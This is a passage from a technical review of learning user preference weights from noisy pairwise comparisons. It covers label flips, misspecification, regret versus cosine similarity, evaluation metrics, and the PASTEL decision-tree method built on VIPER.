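| 1 | 52% | 40,000 |
| 5 | 62% | 1,700 |
| 10 | 73% | 510 |
| 24 | 92% | 230 |
| 50 | 99.3% | 600 |

The best auditor for this purpose is right 92% of the time. An auditor who is right 99.3% of the time has to answer more questions than one who is right 73% of the time, because they make so few informative mistakes.

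Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, prove that perfect answers can leave a learner unable to find the best policy, even if the user compares every pair infinitely often. In one of their examples, a safe action earns 0, and a risky action earns either −10 or a prize, with equal probability. A user who judges outcomes by their reward ranks the prize first, the safe result second and the loss last whether the prize is 9 or 11, but the risky action is worth taking only if the prize exceeds 10. Noisy answers would distinguish the two cases by showing how strongly the user prefers the prize. If the user instead compares recordings by regret, perfect answers are enough.

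I don't think this is a reason to prefer careless users, because perfect answers also reveal ratios when the questions trade one feature against another. The auditor values a position test as much as 6.7 leaves, so a perfect auditor accepts six extra leaves in exchange for the test and refuses seven, other things being equal. Those two answers place the exchange rate between six and seven leaves. Noise helps most when the set of questions is fixed and contains few such trade-offs.

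*Finite sample rates for logistic regression with small noise or few samples* (Kuchelmeister and van de Geer, 2023) bounds the errors in the estimate's direction and length separately. It assumes normally distributed inputs and answers with probit noise, where σ is the ratio of noise to signal. With enough data, the error in direction is at most of order √(σ d ln n / n), and the error in length is at most of order √(d ln n / (n σ³)). Less noise therefore makes the direction easier to learn and the length harder. Since only the direction of θ matters for choosing a tree, a program that asks well-spread questions should do better with a consistent user.

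### What goes wrong with few answers

The estimate is right on average only in large samples. In small ones, logistic regression tends to exaggerate the weights. In the extreme case, some weight vector explains every answer. Lengthening that vector always makes the answers more probable, so the likelihood has no maximum and the estimate grows without bound. Kuchelmeister and van de Geer cap the estimate's length.

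When there are only a few answers, some weight vector can easily fit them all, even if they are random. If a user tosses a coin to answer each of ten questions about four features, a 1965 formula by Thomas Cover gives about a 25% chance that some weight vector fits every answer. With 20 questions, the chance drops to 0.2%. A perfect fit to ten answers therefore doesn't show that the user was consistent or that the weights are right.

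When the noise is low or the sample is small, many directions may fit all the answers equally well. Kuchelmeister and van de Geer show that the error in direction is then at most of order d ln n / n, as it would be without noise. The length of the estimate is uninformative in this case, so a long θ̂ after 20 questions is not evidence of strong preferences or a careful user.

### Slips that the model ignores

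Now suppose that the user also reverses a share ε of the answers at random, and the program fits the plain Bradley–Terry model anyway. The chance of observing the first option becomes ε + (1 − 2ε)p. Near a tie, p is about ½ + βθ·Δ/4, so the observed chance is about

½ + (1 − 2ε) βθ·Δ/4.

Flips at rate ε multiply the signal by 1 − 2ε and leave the randomness of each answer almost unchanged. The program therefore needs 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many answers to reach the same relative precision, which is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 times at 20%, 6.3 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, find the same factor in a method that trains language models on preferences. They bound the error of a version corrected for flips by a multiple of (1/(1 − 2ε))√(d/n), where d is the number of parameters and n is the number of preferences,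 so n must be 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as large to give the same bound as without flips.

Flipped answers do more damage on easy questions. If the user would otherwise be right 95% of the time, flipping 10% of answers multiplies the number needed by 4.0, compared with 1.6 when the user would otherwise be right about half the time, even if the program knows the flip rate. This is because a rare mistake on an easy question, which would be informative without flips, is now probably a slip.

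If the program does not account for the flips, it will not learn the right weights, however many answers it gets. For example, suppose a user with βθ = (1, 3) answers questions whose options differ by 1 in a single feature. Without flips, the user answers correctly 73.1% of the time on the first feature and 95.3% on the second. With 10% flips, these rates fall to 68.5% and 86.2%, and the program uses the log-odds of these lower rates as the weights.

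| Flip rate | First weight | Second weight | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 2.82 | 2.9 |
| 10% | 0.78 | 1.83 | 2.4 |
| 20% | 0.57 | 1.22 | 2.1 |

Flips shrink both weights, but they shrink the larger one more, so the estimated weights are closer to equal. At a flip rate of 10%, no estimated weight can exceed ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2, however much the user cares about the feature. The distortion is greater for a user who is otherwise more consistent. Doubling β gives βθ = (2, 6), which 10% flips turn into (1.42, 2.18), reducing the ratio between the weights from 3 to 1.5.

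*Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) shows the same failure in a simulation of a related multiclass model. As the sample size n grew, the error of ordinary logistic regression on noisy labels did not fall, while a corrected estimator's error fell in proportion to 1/n.

With 40 answers, 20 per feature, and 10% flips, the random error in the logarithm of the ratio is about 0.71 and the bias is 0.24. The large-sample formula is rough here, since without flips the user would get all 20 questions on the second feature right 38% of the time. The bias equals the random error at around 180 answers per feature. In a short session, then, flips do more harm by adding to an already large random error than by distorting the ratio. If the slip rate is near the 1% that Boerstler and colleagues' easy kidney questions suggest, the bias barely matters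 at any sample size, though the rate for decision trees may well be higher.

### When the direction survives

If the two options in every question are nearly tied for the user, flipped answers shrink all the weights by about the same factor, so the vector's direction barely changes. For example, a user with βθ = (0.1, 0.3) and 10% of answers flipped appears to have βθ = (0.080, 0.239), and the ratio of the weights is still 3.0.

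A more general condition concerns how the feature differences are distributed. Ruud (1983), in *Sufficient Conditions for the Consistency of Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, gave conditions under which choice models recover the weights up to scale even when they assume the wrong noise distribution. Li and Duan (1989), in *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation*, extended the idea to almost any curve linking the utility gap to the answer. *Optimal linear estimation under unknown nonlinear transform* (2015) treats logistic regression with flipped answers as the ordinary model with a different curve, so flips fit this framework too.

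Li and Duan require the inputs to be sampled at random from a distribution in which the average of any other weighted sum of the features, at a given utility gap, is a linear function of that gap. Elliptically symmetric distributions, such as the normal distribution, satisfy this. Their points form a round cloud, or one stretched along some axes.

If the cloud is centred on zero, the best fit points along θ. For any candidate weight vector b, the prediction b·Δ is the sum of a multiple of the true gap θ·Δ and a remainder that averages zero at every gap. The answers depend only on the gap, so the remainder cannot help to predict them. Because the logistic loss is convex, adding the remainder either raises the average loss or leaves it unchanged. Some multiple of θ therefore fits at least as well as b.

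Questions that test one feature at a time break this condition, even if they cover every feature equally and in both orders, because the cloud of feature differences is then a cross instead of a disc. With true weights of 1 and 3, for example, a utility gap of 1 always comes from the first feature and a gap of 3 always from the second. Tree features make a round cloud unlikely anyway, because a yes-or-no feature can differ only by −1, 0 or 1, leaf counts are whole numbers, and many good trees for CartPole earn exactly the same reward. A program that chooses each question based on earlier answers departs even further from random sampling.

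Economists had similar doubts early on. Cramer (2005), in *Omitted Variables and Misspecified Disturbances in the Logit Model*, quotes Ruud himself calling the underlying assumption "too restrictive to be generally applicable". Guggisberg (2018), in *Misspecified Discrete Choice Models and Huber-White Standard Errors*, likewise holds that a wrong choice model usually leads to inconsistent estimates. However, a slight departure from the assumption need not cause a large error. Duan and Li (1991), in *A Bias Bound for Least Squares Linear Regression*, derive a limit on the bias for least squares, a simpler method, when the assumption fails.

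When the condition fails, Hjort explains, the fit converges to the "least false" weights, those whose predicted probabilities lie closest to the true ones on average over the questions asked. Two laboratories that study the same phenomenon with different questions will therefore converge on different answers. For example, with the same user and the same 10% flips, if the questions on the second feature use a difference of ⅓ instead of 1, both kinds of question have a gap of 1, and the estimate becomes (0.78, 2.33), which has the correct ratio of 3. Hjort also shows that the Bayesian estimate converges to the same least false weights, so a prior belief about the weights makes no difference in the long run.

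One very simple estimator ignores flips altogether. Score each answer as +1 or −1, multiply it by Δ, and average over the questions. *Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* (2015) proves that random flips multiply this average by 1 − 2ε and leave its direction unchanged, whatever the distribution of the inputs. But a direction that flips cannot change may still be the wrong one. In the example with weights 1 and 3, the average has a ratio of 1.96 with or without flips, which is further from 3 than the logistic estimate at a flip rate of 20%. (Methods that correct the logistic fit itself come later.)

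### Missing features and position bias

An unlisted feature distorts the weights in two ways. Suppose that the auditor likes round thresholds and the program has no entry for them. If round thresholds are unrelated to the listed features, they act as extra noise and shrink the other weights. Cramer gives the factor as

1 / √(1 + w² v / 3.29),

where w is the weight of the omitted feature in βθ, v is its variance, and 3.29 is the variance of the logistic noise. He simulated 3,000 answers a hundred times, with two unrelated features and the noise contributing equally. Leaving one feature out lowered the other's weight from 1.00 to 0.66 on average, and to 0.61 when the omitted feature was of the yes-or-no kind. The formula predicts about 0.71, and Cramer attributes the rest to noise that no longer has a logistic shape. The average effect of the remaining feature on the probability of an answer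 hardly changed. This shrinkage is fairly harmless for choosing a tree, since it affects all the remaining weights to a similar degree.

Noise distorts the estimate more when it is correlated with a tree's features. Suppose round thresholds are worth 0.2 to the auditor, and a tree with ten fewer leaves is 30 percentage points more likely to have them. The estimated value of having ten fewer leaves then rises by roughly 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. Avoiding ten leaves is worth 0.15 to the auditor but appears to be worth 0.21, or 2.1 position tests instead of 1.5. Collecting more answers of the same kind only brings the estimate closer to 0.21.

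A designer can't just list every feature to avoid missing one, because with 40 answers every extra feature adds to the random error, as the √(d/n) in Zhu and colleagues' bound implies. *Specification Analysis for Quantal Choice Models* concludes that omitting a variable can change the estimates of the others, whereas superfluous variables do not stop those estimates from converging to the right values as the sample grows.

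Position bias can reverse the ranking of two weights. Suppose the auditor's log-odds of choosing a tree rise by 0.5 when it is shown first. Suppose also that the program always shows the tree with the position test first and, in questions about size, always shows the smaller tree second. The position test, which is truly worth 1.0, then appears to be worth 1.0 + 0.5 = 1.5, and avoiding ten leaves, which is truly worth 1.5, appears to be worth 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0. A program that always shows its current favourite first could easily produce this pattern.

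With the order shuffled, the two estimates are 0.94 and 1.42, and their ratio is 1.5 again. Shuffling also lets the program estimate the bias directly by adding a constant term to the fit. If the order never varies, the program cannot separate the bias from the preference.

### An experiment with 300,000 noisy labels

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a 70-billion-parameter language model's scores for chatbot responses as the true reward. The researchers used these scores to label up to 300,000 pairs of responses, either without noise or with Bradley–Terry noise, which changed 33.6% of the labels. They trained smaller models to predict the labels, then had each one pick the best of up to 8,192 responses and measured the true reward of its choice.

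Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the best reward that a small model achieved grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Noise did not change this pattern much. The predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variation without noise and 95.1% with it for the smallest model, and 98.9% and 96.3% for the next size up. Aouad and colleagues suspect that when labels are noisy, it takes larger samples for the pattern to show clearly.

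This is good evidence that learning can continue when a third of the labels are wrong, provided that the noise fits the model. Bradley–Terry errors are most common on pairs with similar rewards. If the user had reversed 33.6% of the answers regardless of the difference in reward, the multiplier near a tie would be 9.3, and a fit that ignored the flips would also be biased. The share of wrong labels is therefore not very informative without knowing which pairs were mislabeled. The percentages of explained variation describe the shape of the curve, not how much the noise reduced the reward.

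The experiment offers little reassurance for a person who answers 20 to 40 questions about decision trees. Its smallest sample was 15 times as large as a 40-question session, no people took part, and the learners were language models that predicted rewards rather than estimating a preference vector. The auditor's table is closer to that person's situation, and it shows that the program could still have the wrong sign on reward after ten well-behaved answers per feature.

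## How is robustness to noise measured, and when does an error change the chosen tree?

A wrong estimate θ̂ of the user's true weights θ does no harm if it leads to the same tree as θ. Researchers can score a learner by how closely θ̂ matches θ, or by how much the user values the tree that the program picks with θ̂. These two scores can rank two estimates in opposite orders.

### A closer estimate can pick a worse tree

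Suppose a program can offer three trees, and the user cares only about reward and simplicity, each scored from 0 to 1. The user's true weights are (0.6, 0.4). Two noisy sessions produce the estimates (0.45, 0.55) and (0.75, 0.25).

| Tree | Reward | Simplicity | True utility | Utility under (0.45, 0.55) | Utility under (0.75, 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.560 | 0.800 |
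| B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.76 | 0.745 | 0.775 |
| C | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 | 0.730 | 0.550 |

Both estimates are off by 0.15 on each weight. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, θ·θ̂ / (‖θ‖ ‖θ̂‖). It is 0.956 for the first estimate and 0.965 for the second, so the second is closer in direction to the true weights. But the first estimate leads to the best tree, B, while the second leads to A, which gives the user 0.08 less utility.

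Let w be the weight on reward and 1 − w the weight on simplicity. The utilities are then 0.2 + 0.8w for A, 0.7 + 0.1w for B and 1 − 0.6w for C. B beats A when w is below 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71, and beats C when w is above 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. The true value of 0.6 is 0.11 below the upper limit and 0.17 above the lower one, so an error of 0.15 changes the tree if it is towards reward but not if it is towards simplicity.

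In this example, the program picks B for any estimate with a cosine similarity above 0.979 and a different tree for any estimate below 0.943. Between those values, the similarity alone doesn't determine which tree it picks.

*Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) gives a similar example with a robot that trades off path length against jerky movement. The user weights both at 0.5. The estimates (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4) have the same cosine similarity to the true weights, 0.98. On one route, the first estimate loses 0.08 and the second loses 0.52. With a different goal, the first loses 0.17 and the second loses nothing. So which direction of error is safe depends on the available options as well as on the user.

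### Regions of weights

The same reasoning works for any number of trees and features. Tree i is the best choice for every θ that satisfies

θ·(fᵢ − fⱼ) ≥ 0 for every other tree j.

Each of these conditions restricts the weights to one side of a hyperplane through the origin, so the weights that favour tree i form a cone with its tip at the origin. An error changes the chosen tree when it moves the estimated weights from one tree's cone into another's.

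*Bayesian Active Learning for Collaborative Task Specification Using Equivalence Regions* (2019) applies this idea to robot paths. Its learner only has to find the region that contains the user's weights. The paper proves that the learner eventually finds this region if the user is right more than half the time and the questions are informative enough, but the proof doesn't limit how many answers this takes. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) uses a similar goal to choose questions. Once every plausible set of weights ranks the options the same way, further questions have no value, even if the weights are still uncertain.

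Some good trees have no region. A tree with features (0.6, 0.8) would lie on the Pareto frontier of the example, since none of the other three trees matches it on both features. However, its utility is 0.8 − 0.2w, and B or C has higher utility at every w, so no linear estimate, right or wrong, would make it the chosen tree.

How much the user loses from a mistake also depends on where the true weights lie within their region. If the program wrongly picks A instead of B, the user loses 0.5 − 0.7w, where w is now the true weight. This loss is 0.08 at w = 0.6 and 0.01 at w = 0.7. A user whose true weights are close to the region's boundary will often get the wrong tree but lose little, because A and B are nearly tied for that user.

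### A limit on the loss

We can bound the loss without drawing the regions. Let f* be the features of the user's best tree and f̂ those of the tree that the program picks. The regret is θ·(f* − f̂). The program picked f̂ because θ̂·f̂ was at least as large as θ̂·f*, so θ̂·(f* − f̂) is zero or negative, and subtracting it from the regret cannot make the result smaller:

regret = θ·(f* − f̂) ≤ (θ − θ̂)·(f* − f̂) ≤ ‖θ − θ̂‖ ‖f* − f̂‖.

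The last step holds because a dot product never exceeds the product of the two vectors' lengths. The regret is at most the length of the error in θ times the distance between the two trees' feature vectors. For the estimate (0.75, 0.25), the error has length 0.212 and the distance between A and B is 0.539, so the bound is 0.114, compared with a true regret of 0.08.

The length of θ̂ is arbitrary, so we can rescale it to be as close to θ as possible. The error then has length ‖θ‖ sin φ, where φ is the angle between the two vectors, and the bound in the example tightens to 0.102. So cosine similarity limits regret as long as the trees' features are not too far apart. Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that regret can be arbitrarily large at any cosine similarity below 1, but for weights of a fixed length, this requires the distance between the options to be unbounded. Rescaling four features to run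 from 0 to 1 caps that distance at 2.

Flanigan and Si (2026) prove in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* that, for features between 0 and 1, regret is at most twice the sum of the absolute errors in the weights. A bound of this kind is often too loose to be useful. In the example, the bound is 0.6, but even the worst of the three trees has a regret of only 0.12.

The bound can also be loose because it counts errors in every direction, including those in which the trees hardly differ. Shao and colleagues give an example with three policies whose scores on three objectives are (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, η), with η tiny. Comparisons among these policies reveal almost nothing about the third weight, so its error may be huge. Their procedure chose the third policy because no other policy scores much higher in that direction, so even a large error in the third weight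 does little harm. Similarly, if every good tree for CartPole earns 500 points, a badly wrong weight on reward barely affects the choice among them. But if the program also considers trees that drop the pole, the same error could lead it to choose one of those.

### More trees make mistakes more frequent and cheaper

If we add a fourth tree, D, with features (0.92, 0.5), its true utility is 0.752, just below B's 0.76. D is the best choice for reward weights between 0.625 and about 0.79, so the highest reward weight at which B is chosen falls from 0.71 to 0.625. Overestimating the reward weight by 0.03 is now enough to change the chosen tree. But with the estimate (0.75, 0.25), the chosen tree is now D instead of A, which reduces the utility loss from 0.08 to 0.008.

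The next table shows how these effects combine, assuming the error in the estimated reward weight is normally distributed with mean zero and the standard error given in the first column.

| Standard error | Wrong tree, three trees | Average regret | Wrong tree, with D added | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1% | 0.001 | 31% | 0.003 |
| 0.10 | 17% | 0.015 | 44% | 0.010 |
| 0.20 | 48% | 0.046 | 65% | 0.039 |

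Adding D makes a wrong choice more likely at every level of error. It lowers the average regret when the errors are large, because D often takes the place of A. When the errors are very small, the average regret goes up slightly, since the program would almost always have picked B if D had not been there. (For comparison, the auditor's reward weight still had a standard error of about 0.2 after 100 answers.)

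If the trees lie close together along a smooth, curved frontier, almost every error changes the chosen tree, but only to one a short distance along the frontier. That distance is roughly proportional to the error in the weights. The bound multiplies the distance by the error, so regret shrinks with the square of the error, and halving the error cuts regret to about a quarter.

A program such as PASTEL, which keeps evolving new trees, approaches this situation but never quite reaches it, because some features change only in steps. If the user cares a lot about whether a tree tests the cart's position, an error that changes whether the chosen tree includes that test may still leave the user with a much worse tree.

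How often noise changes the chosen tree is a poor measure of robustness when there are many candidate trees. A program with a thousand candidates may almost never find the best one and still serve the user better than a program with three.

### What each measure captures

The next table applies the common measures to the two estimates, with only the original three trees available.

| Measure | Estimate (0.45, 0.55) | Estimate (0.75, 0.25) |
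|---|---|---|
| Tree chosen | B | A |
| Cosine similarity | 0.956 | 0.965 |
| Regret | 0 | 0.08 |
| Relative reward | 100% | 89% |
| Alignment score | 1 | 0.33 |
| True rank of the chosen tree | 1st of 3 | 2nd of 3 |
| Accuracy on pairs | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

**Cosine similarity** does not take the trees into account, which is a weakness in this example but useful if the weights will be used again. Someone who plans to fit a tree for a different cart next month needs good weights, and this month's regret may not predict next month's well. Wilde and Alonso-Mora tested this on three robot problems by correlating the reward an estimate earned on one task with its reward on another version of the same task. The average correlation was 0.80 for a robot that serves drinks but only 0.44 and 0.48 for two driving problems.

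A program can also get a high cosine similarity without learning anything about the user's preferences. Equal weights of (0.5, 0.5), which it could guess without asking any questions, have a similarity of 0.981 to the true weights in the example, higher than either estimate.

Regret measures the user's loss, but its units depend on the scale of utility. Relative reward, the utility of the chosen tree divided by that of the best tree, removes this dependence. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) uses it alongside cosine similarity because imperfect weights can still lead to the best behaviour. However, the ratio depends on where zero utility is set. Adding 1.0 to every tree's utility would raise A's relative reward from 89% to 95%, although the user would lose just as much by getting A.

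**The alignment score** avoids this problem by measuring from the worst tree:

alignment score = (utility of the chosen tree − utility of the worst) / (utility of the best − utility of the worst).

For A this is 0.04/0.12 = 0.33. The result now depends on the worst tree, so adding a tree with features (0.1, 0.1) and a utility of 0.10 raises A's score to 0.58/0.66 = 0.88. Milani and colleagues find the two ends of the scale by running their evolutionary search once with θ and once with −θ, so the second search looks for the trees the user would like least. Their scores should therefore be comparable between methods for the same user and task, but a score of 0.9 does not mean that the user would find the tree 90% as good as the best one. The top of the scale is the best tree the search found, and a better one might exist.

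**Rank** is easy to understand but ignores the size of the loss. Choosing A, the second-best of the original three trees, loses 0.08. After D is added, D is the second-best, and choosing it loses 0.008. *DT-PBO* uses a related measure, the number of options that the model places above the user's true favourite. This measures where the model ranks the favourite rather than where the user would rank the recommended option.

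Both estimates order two of the three pairs correctly, so accuracy on unseen comparisons does not distinguish them. The first reverses A and C, which does no harm because the program recommends neither. The second reverses A and B, which changes the recommendation.

An advantage of accuracy is that measuring it doesn't require the true weights, so researchers can use it with real people. But people's answers to the test questions are noisy too. If the user in the example answers with β = 10, even the true weights would predict only 69% of answers to the three pairs, compared with 62% for the first estimate and 56% for the second. The first estimate's 62% should therefore be judged against a maximum of 69%, not 100%. Likelihood doesn't require the true weights either, and it also gives credit for well-judged confidence, but *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* notes that its value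 has no direct interpretation and is suited to comparing methods.

A program may also recommend options unlike any in the test questions. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, show that a learned reward function can have a low error on realistic data and still lead to a policy with high regret. They find similar problems when training uses policy regularisation, a common safeguard in RLHF. A search that breeds trees to maximise θ̂·f runs the same risk, because it can move to parts of the feature space where the user has made no comparisons.

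### Averages, worst cases and single choices

How well cosine similarity predicts regret seems to depend on whether researchers average over many decisions. Wilde and Alonso-Mora drew sets of 100 random weight vectors and treated each vector as a possible estimate of a user's weights. For a single user and task, the correlation between cosine similarity and relative reward averaged only 0.41 to 0.45 across the three robot problems, with individual values from −0.39 to 0.96. In some tasks, estimates with a similarity of about 0.95 earned less than a quarter of the normalised reward. Many of these random estimates were much worse than a learner's would be, so learned weights might give different results.

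Flanigan and Si found a much closer relationship between cosine similarity and average regret. Their simulated user chose among five candidates with five features each, as in the kidney questions, and they averaged the regret over 300 random decisions. Averaging smooths out the jumps at the boundaries between regions, which probably explains most of the difference from the robot results. Someone who wants a single decision tree makes one choice from one set of trees, so the robot results are the more relevant warning.

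The same experiment shows how much information an average can leave out. The learner assumed Bradley–Terry noise with β = 10. The simulated users departed from this model only when they were indifferent or torn between two candidates, and they did so in one of three ways. Flanigan and Si divided average regret by the typical utility gap between the best and worst candidates, and worst-case regret by the largest such gap.

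| How the undecided user answers | Average regret | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Lets the most important decisive feature settle it | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picks the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

Users who flipped coins got better decisions on average than users who relied on one feature, but the coin-flippers' worst decision was worse. Flanigan and Si explain that relying on one feature exaggerates weights that are already large, so the resulting mistakes still favour something the user values. Coin flips shift the weights in an arbitrary direction, and any such shift will lead to a bad result in some decision.

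Worst-case regret is also useful because a program can calculate it without knowing θ. Suppose the answers so far show only that the reward weight lies between 0.5 and 0.8. B's regret is then at most 0.06, at a weight of 0.8, while A's can reach 0.15, at a weight of 0.5. B is the safer recommendation, and the program can tell the user the most they could lose by accepting it.

Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, choose questions and recommendations by such guarantees. They compared their method with several published ones on 50 simulated users. After ten questions, the option it recommended ranked 4.3 on average in the user's order of preference, slightly worse than the best rival's 4.0. For the worst-off user, however, its recommendation ranked about 14th and the rival's about 19th, so which method is better depends on whether they are compared by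 average or worst-case rank.

### Variation across runs

Average regret also doesn't show how much results differ between users. With the three trees and a standard error of 0.1, the average regret is 0.015, but about 83% of users have no regret, 13% have a regret of 0.08 and 4% have a regret of 0.12. Twenty runs would estimate the average with a standard error of about 0.008, about half the size of the average. *DT-PBO* uses 20 runs with different starting questions in its main benchmark, which has no noise. Milani and colleagues use 35 preference vectors with three random seeds each, and 105 runs would reduce the standard error of the average in this example to 0.003.

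The researchers' error bars show the standard error, which measures how precisely they know the average. The bars shrink as runs are added, even if outcomes for individual users vary just as much. A user who answers 20 questions gets only one run, so the share of runs that end in a large loss is more informative for that user. Three seeds per preference vector are too few to estimate that share for any one user.

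### What a sound noise test reports

The results of a noise test should include the actual flip rate, since β alone does not determine it. At β = 10, the example user wrongly answers 31% of questions about A and B, 40% about A and C, and 23% about B and C.

The flip rate can also differ between methods in the same test. A method that selects close pairs will receive more wrong answers from the same simulated user than one that selects easy pairs. Researchers should therefore count flips separately for each method rather than assume that a shared β makes the noise equal.

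Experimenters can set the noise parameter β by choosing how often a user should err at a typical utility gap. The median gap among the three trees is 0.08. For a user who errs 20% of the time at that gap, β is ln(0.8/0.2)/0.08, or about 17. If the set of trees changes, the gaps change too, and β has to be recalculated.

The test needs several noise levels, including none. Without a noiseless run, nobody can tell whether a poor result comes from wrong answers, too few questions or a weak search for trees. It also helps to distinguish good performance under noise from a small drop in performance caused by noise. A program that ignores the user and always picks the tree with the highest reward has no such drop. In the example, it picks A and loses 0.08 at every noise level, which is worse than the average loss of 0.067 from picking one of the three trees at random.

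Simple baselines like these can be hard to beat. In the example, equal weights pick B and lose nothing. In the experiments by Vayanos and colleagues, asking random questions guaranteed the worst-off user a score of 0.54 after ten questions, on a scale where 0 is the guarantee before any questions and 1 is the guarantee with full knowledge of the user's utility. Four published methods scored between 0.25 and 0.50. Their own method reached 0.91, but unlike the others, it was designed to maximise this guarantee. A comparison that leaves out random questions or equal weights can make a method look more robust than it is.

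Finally, the test should include noise that the learner doesn't assume. Flanigan and Si let their learner keep asking until its estimate settled, so the errors they found were mostly not due to a shortage of answers. When users answered in ways the learner didn't assume, the estimated weights were still off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error, compared with a negligible error when users answered as assumed. For users who let one feature decide, the learner put too much weight on their top feature in 38 of 40 runs. For users who favoured candidates like themselves, it shifted the weights towards the users' own features in 35 of 40. A test cannot reveal this kind of error if the simulated user answers by the Bradley–Terry formula and the learner fits the same formula.

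## How does PASTEL learn decision-tree policies, and what did its noise test show?

PASTEL, short for Preference Aligned Selection of Trees via Evolutionary Learning, asks the user to compare two trees, updates its estimates of the user's weights, evolves new trees to suit those estimates, and asks again. Milani and colleagues found that PASTEL outperformed two simpler methods at all three noise levels tested. Their paper doesn't make clear how noisy the answers were or which level was the noisiest.

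A run has seven steps:

1. Train a neural network on the task and derive a first set of decision trees from it.
2. Set up several different guesses at θ (the experiments used three).
3. Discard every tree that is dominated, meaning that another tree is at least as good on every feature and better on one.
4. Choose two of the remaining trees and ask the user which one they prefer.
5. Adjust every estimate of θ to fit the answer.
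6. For each estimate, breed new trees with a high θ̂·f and add them to the set.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 until the questions run out, then let each estimate cast one vote for the tree it scores highest.

A wrong answer enters at step 5, but it also affects which trees the program breeds and which pairs the user sees next.

### The first trees

The first trees come from a modified version of VIPER, an algorithm that Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). VIPER trains a tree to imitate an expert, here the neural network from step 1. In the first round, the expert performs the task and the tree learns from its actions. In later rounds, the latest tree performs the task and the expert labels each state with the action it would have taken. The next tree is trained on both the new and earlier examples, so it also learns how to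 recover from situations the previous tree got into.

Before it fits each tree, VIPER resamples the examples so that important states appear more often. The weight of a state s is

V(s) − min over a of Q(s, a),

where V(s) is the future reward if the expert acts from s onwards, and Q(s, a) is the future reward if the agent first takes action a and the expert then takes over. When the pole is about to fall, a wrong push forfeits all later reward, so the weight is large. When the pole is upright and still, either push will do. Bastani and colleagues show why it isn't enough to count disagreements with the expert. In an example they constructed, a policy that differs from the expert in a single state earns nothing, while one that differs almost everywhere earns nearly the maximum.

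The weighting also makes the trees smaller. To play the video game Pong perfectly, VIPER needed 769 nodes, while DAGGER, the older method it builds on, needed 7,967. On a version of the cart-pole task, a tree with one test and two leaves got a perfect score. However, *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees do not make the best trade-off between size and performance. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that people cannot work through deep VIPER trees by hand.

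VIPER normally returns only its best tree. To get more variety, Milani and colleagues ran it with several depth limits and kept the trees from every round. This step doesn't consult the user, so wrong answers can't affect the first trees. But those trees limit what the early questions can reveal.

### How PASTEL chooses a question

If one tree earns more reward than another, is smaller and is no worse in any other way, any user who likes reward and dislikes size will choose it, whatever the exact weights. Asking a user to compare these trees would reveal almost nothing about how that user trades off reward against size. PASTEL therefore keeps only the Pareto frontier, the trees that survive step 3. To find these trees, it must know in advance whether more or less of each feature is better. Noise can't corrupt that information, but PASTEL may discard the trees that a user with unusual tastes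 would like best.

Milani and colleagues note that with two features, the frontier of a randomly scattered set grows only with the logarithm of the number of trees. Their experiments used four features, which puts more trees on the frontier. If the features were unrelated and had no ties, about 76 of 1,000 trees would be on the frontier with four features, compared with seven or eight with two. Keeping only those 76 would still reduce the number of possible pairs from about 500,000 to under 3,000.

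The filter also removes the questions that users find easiest. An attentive user would almost never choose a dominated tree, so keeping a few pairs that include one could have helped detect mistaken answers.

To choose among the remaining pairs, PASTEL works out where each estimate would move after either answer. Let p be the estimate's predicted probability that the user prefers the first tree, and η the size of the trial step. The two possible results are

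θ̂ + η(1 − p)Δ if the user picks the first tree, and
θ̂ − ηpΔ if the user picks the second.

The two results differ by ηΔ for any value of p, so the distance between them is η times the length of Δ. PASTEL computes the cosine similarity between them, averages it over the estimates, and asks the user about the pair with the lowest average.

The rule favours pairs whose Δ is long and at right angles to θ̂, because a step at right angles to a vector turns it more than a step along it. For a Δ at right angles, θ̂·Δ is zero, so the model predicts a tie. The table shows this calculation for an invented estimate, θ̂ = (2, 1), with η = 1.

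| Feature difference Δ | Predicted chance that the user picks the first tree | Cosine similarity of the two results |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, −1) | 50% | 0.88 |
| (1, 0) | 88% | 0.96 |
| (0.25, −0.5) | 50% | 0.97 |
| (1, 0.5) | 92% | 1.00 |

PASTEL would ask about the first pair. If the estimate is roughly right, the user is almost indifferent between those two trees, so the answer is nearly random. Early in a session, the estimate may be far off, and the user can find it easy to choose between trees that are predicted to tie. The share of wrong answers should therefore rise as the estimate improves.

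The rule may still be reasonable under Bradley–Terry noise, because the Fisher information β²p(1 − p)ΔΔᵀ is also largest when the difference Δ is long and the choice is close. It is riskier with users who guess whenever two trees seem about equally good.

Milani and colleagues took the practice of keeping several estimates from query by committee, a 1992 method that selects cases on which its models disagree. But PASTEL's rule scores each estimate separately, without comparing them. For example, with estimates (3, 0) and (−3, 0) and a pair with Δ = (1, 0), the first estimate gives the first tree a 95% chance of being preferred and the second gives it 5%. With η = 1, neither answer would change the direction of either estimate, so the pair gets a similarity of 1.00, the worst possible score, even though the estimates favor opposite trees.

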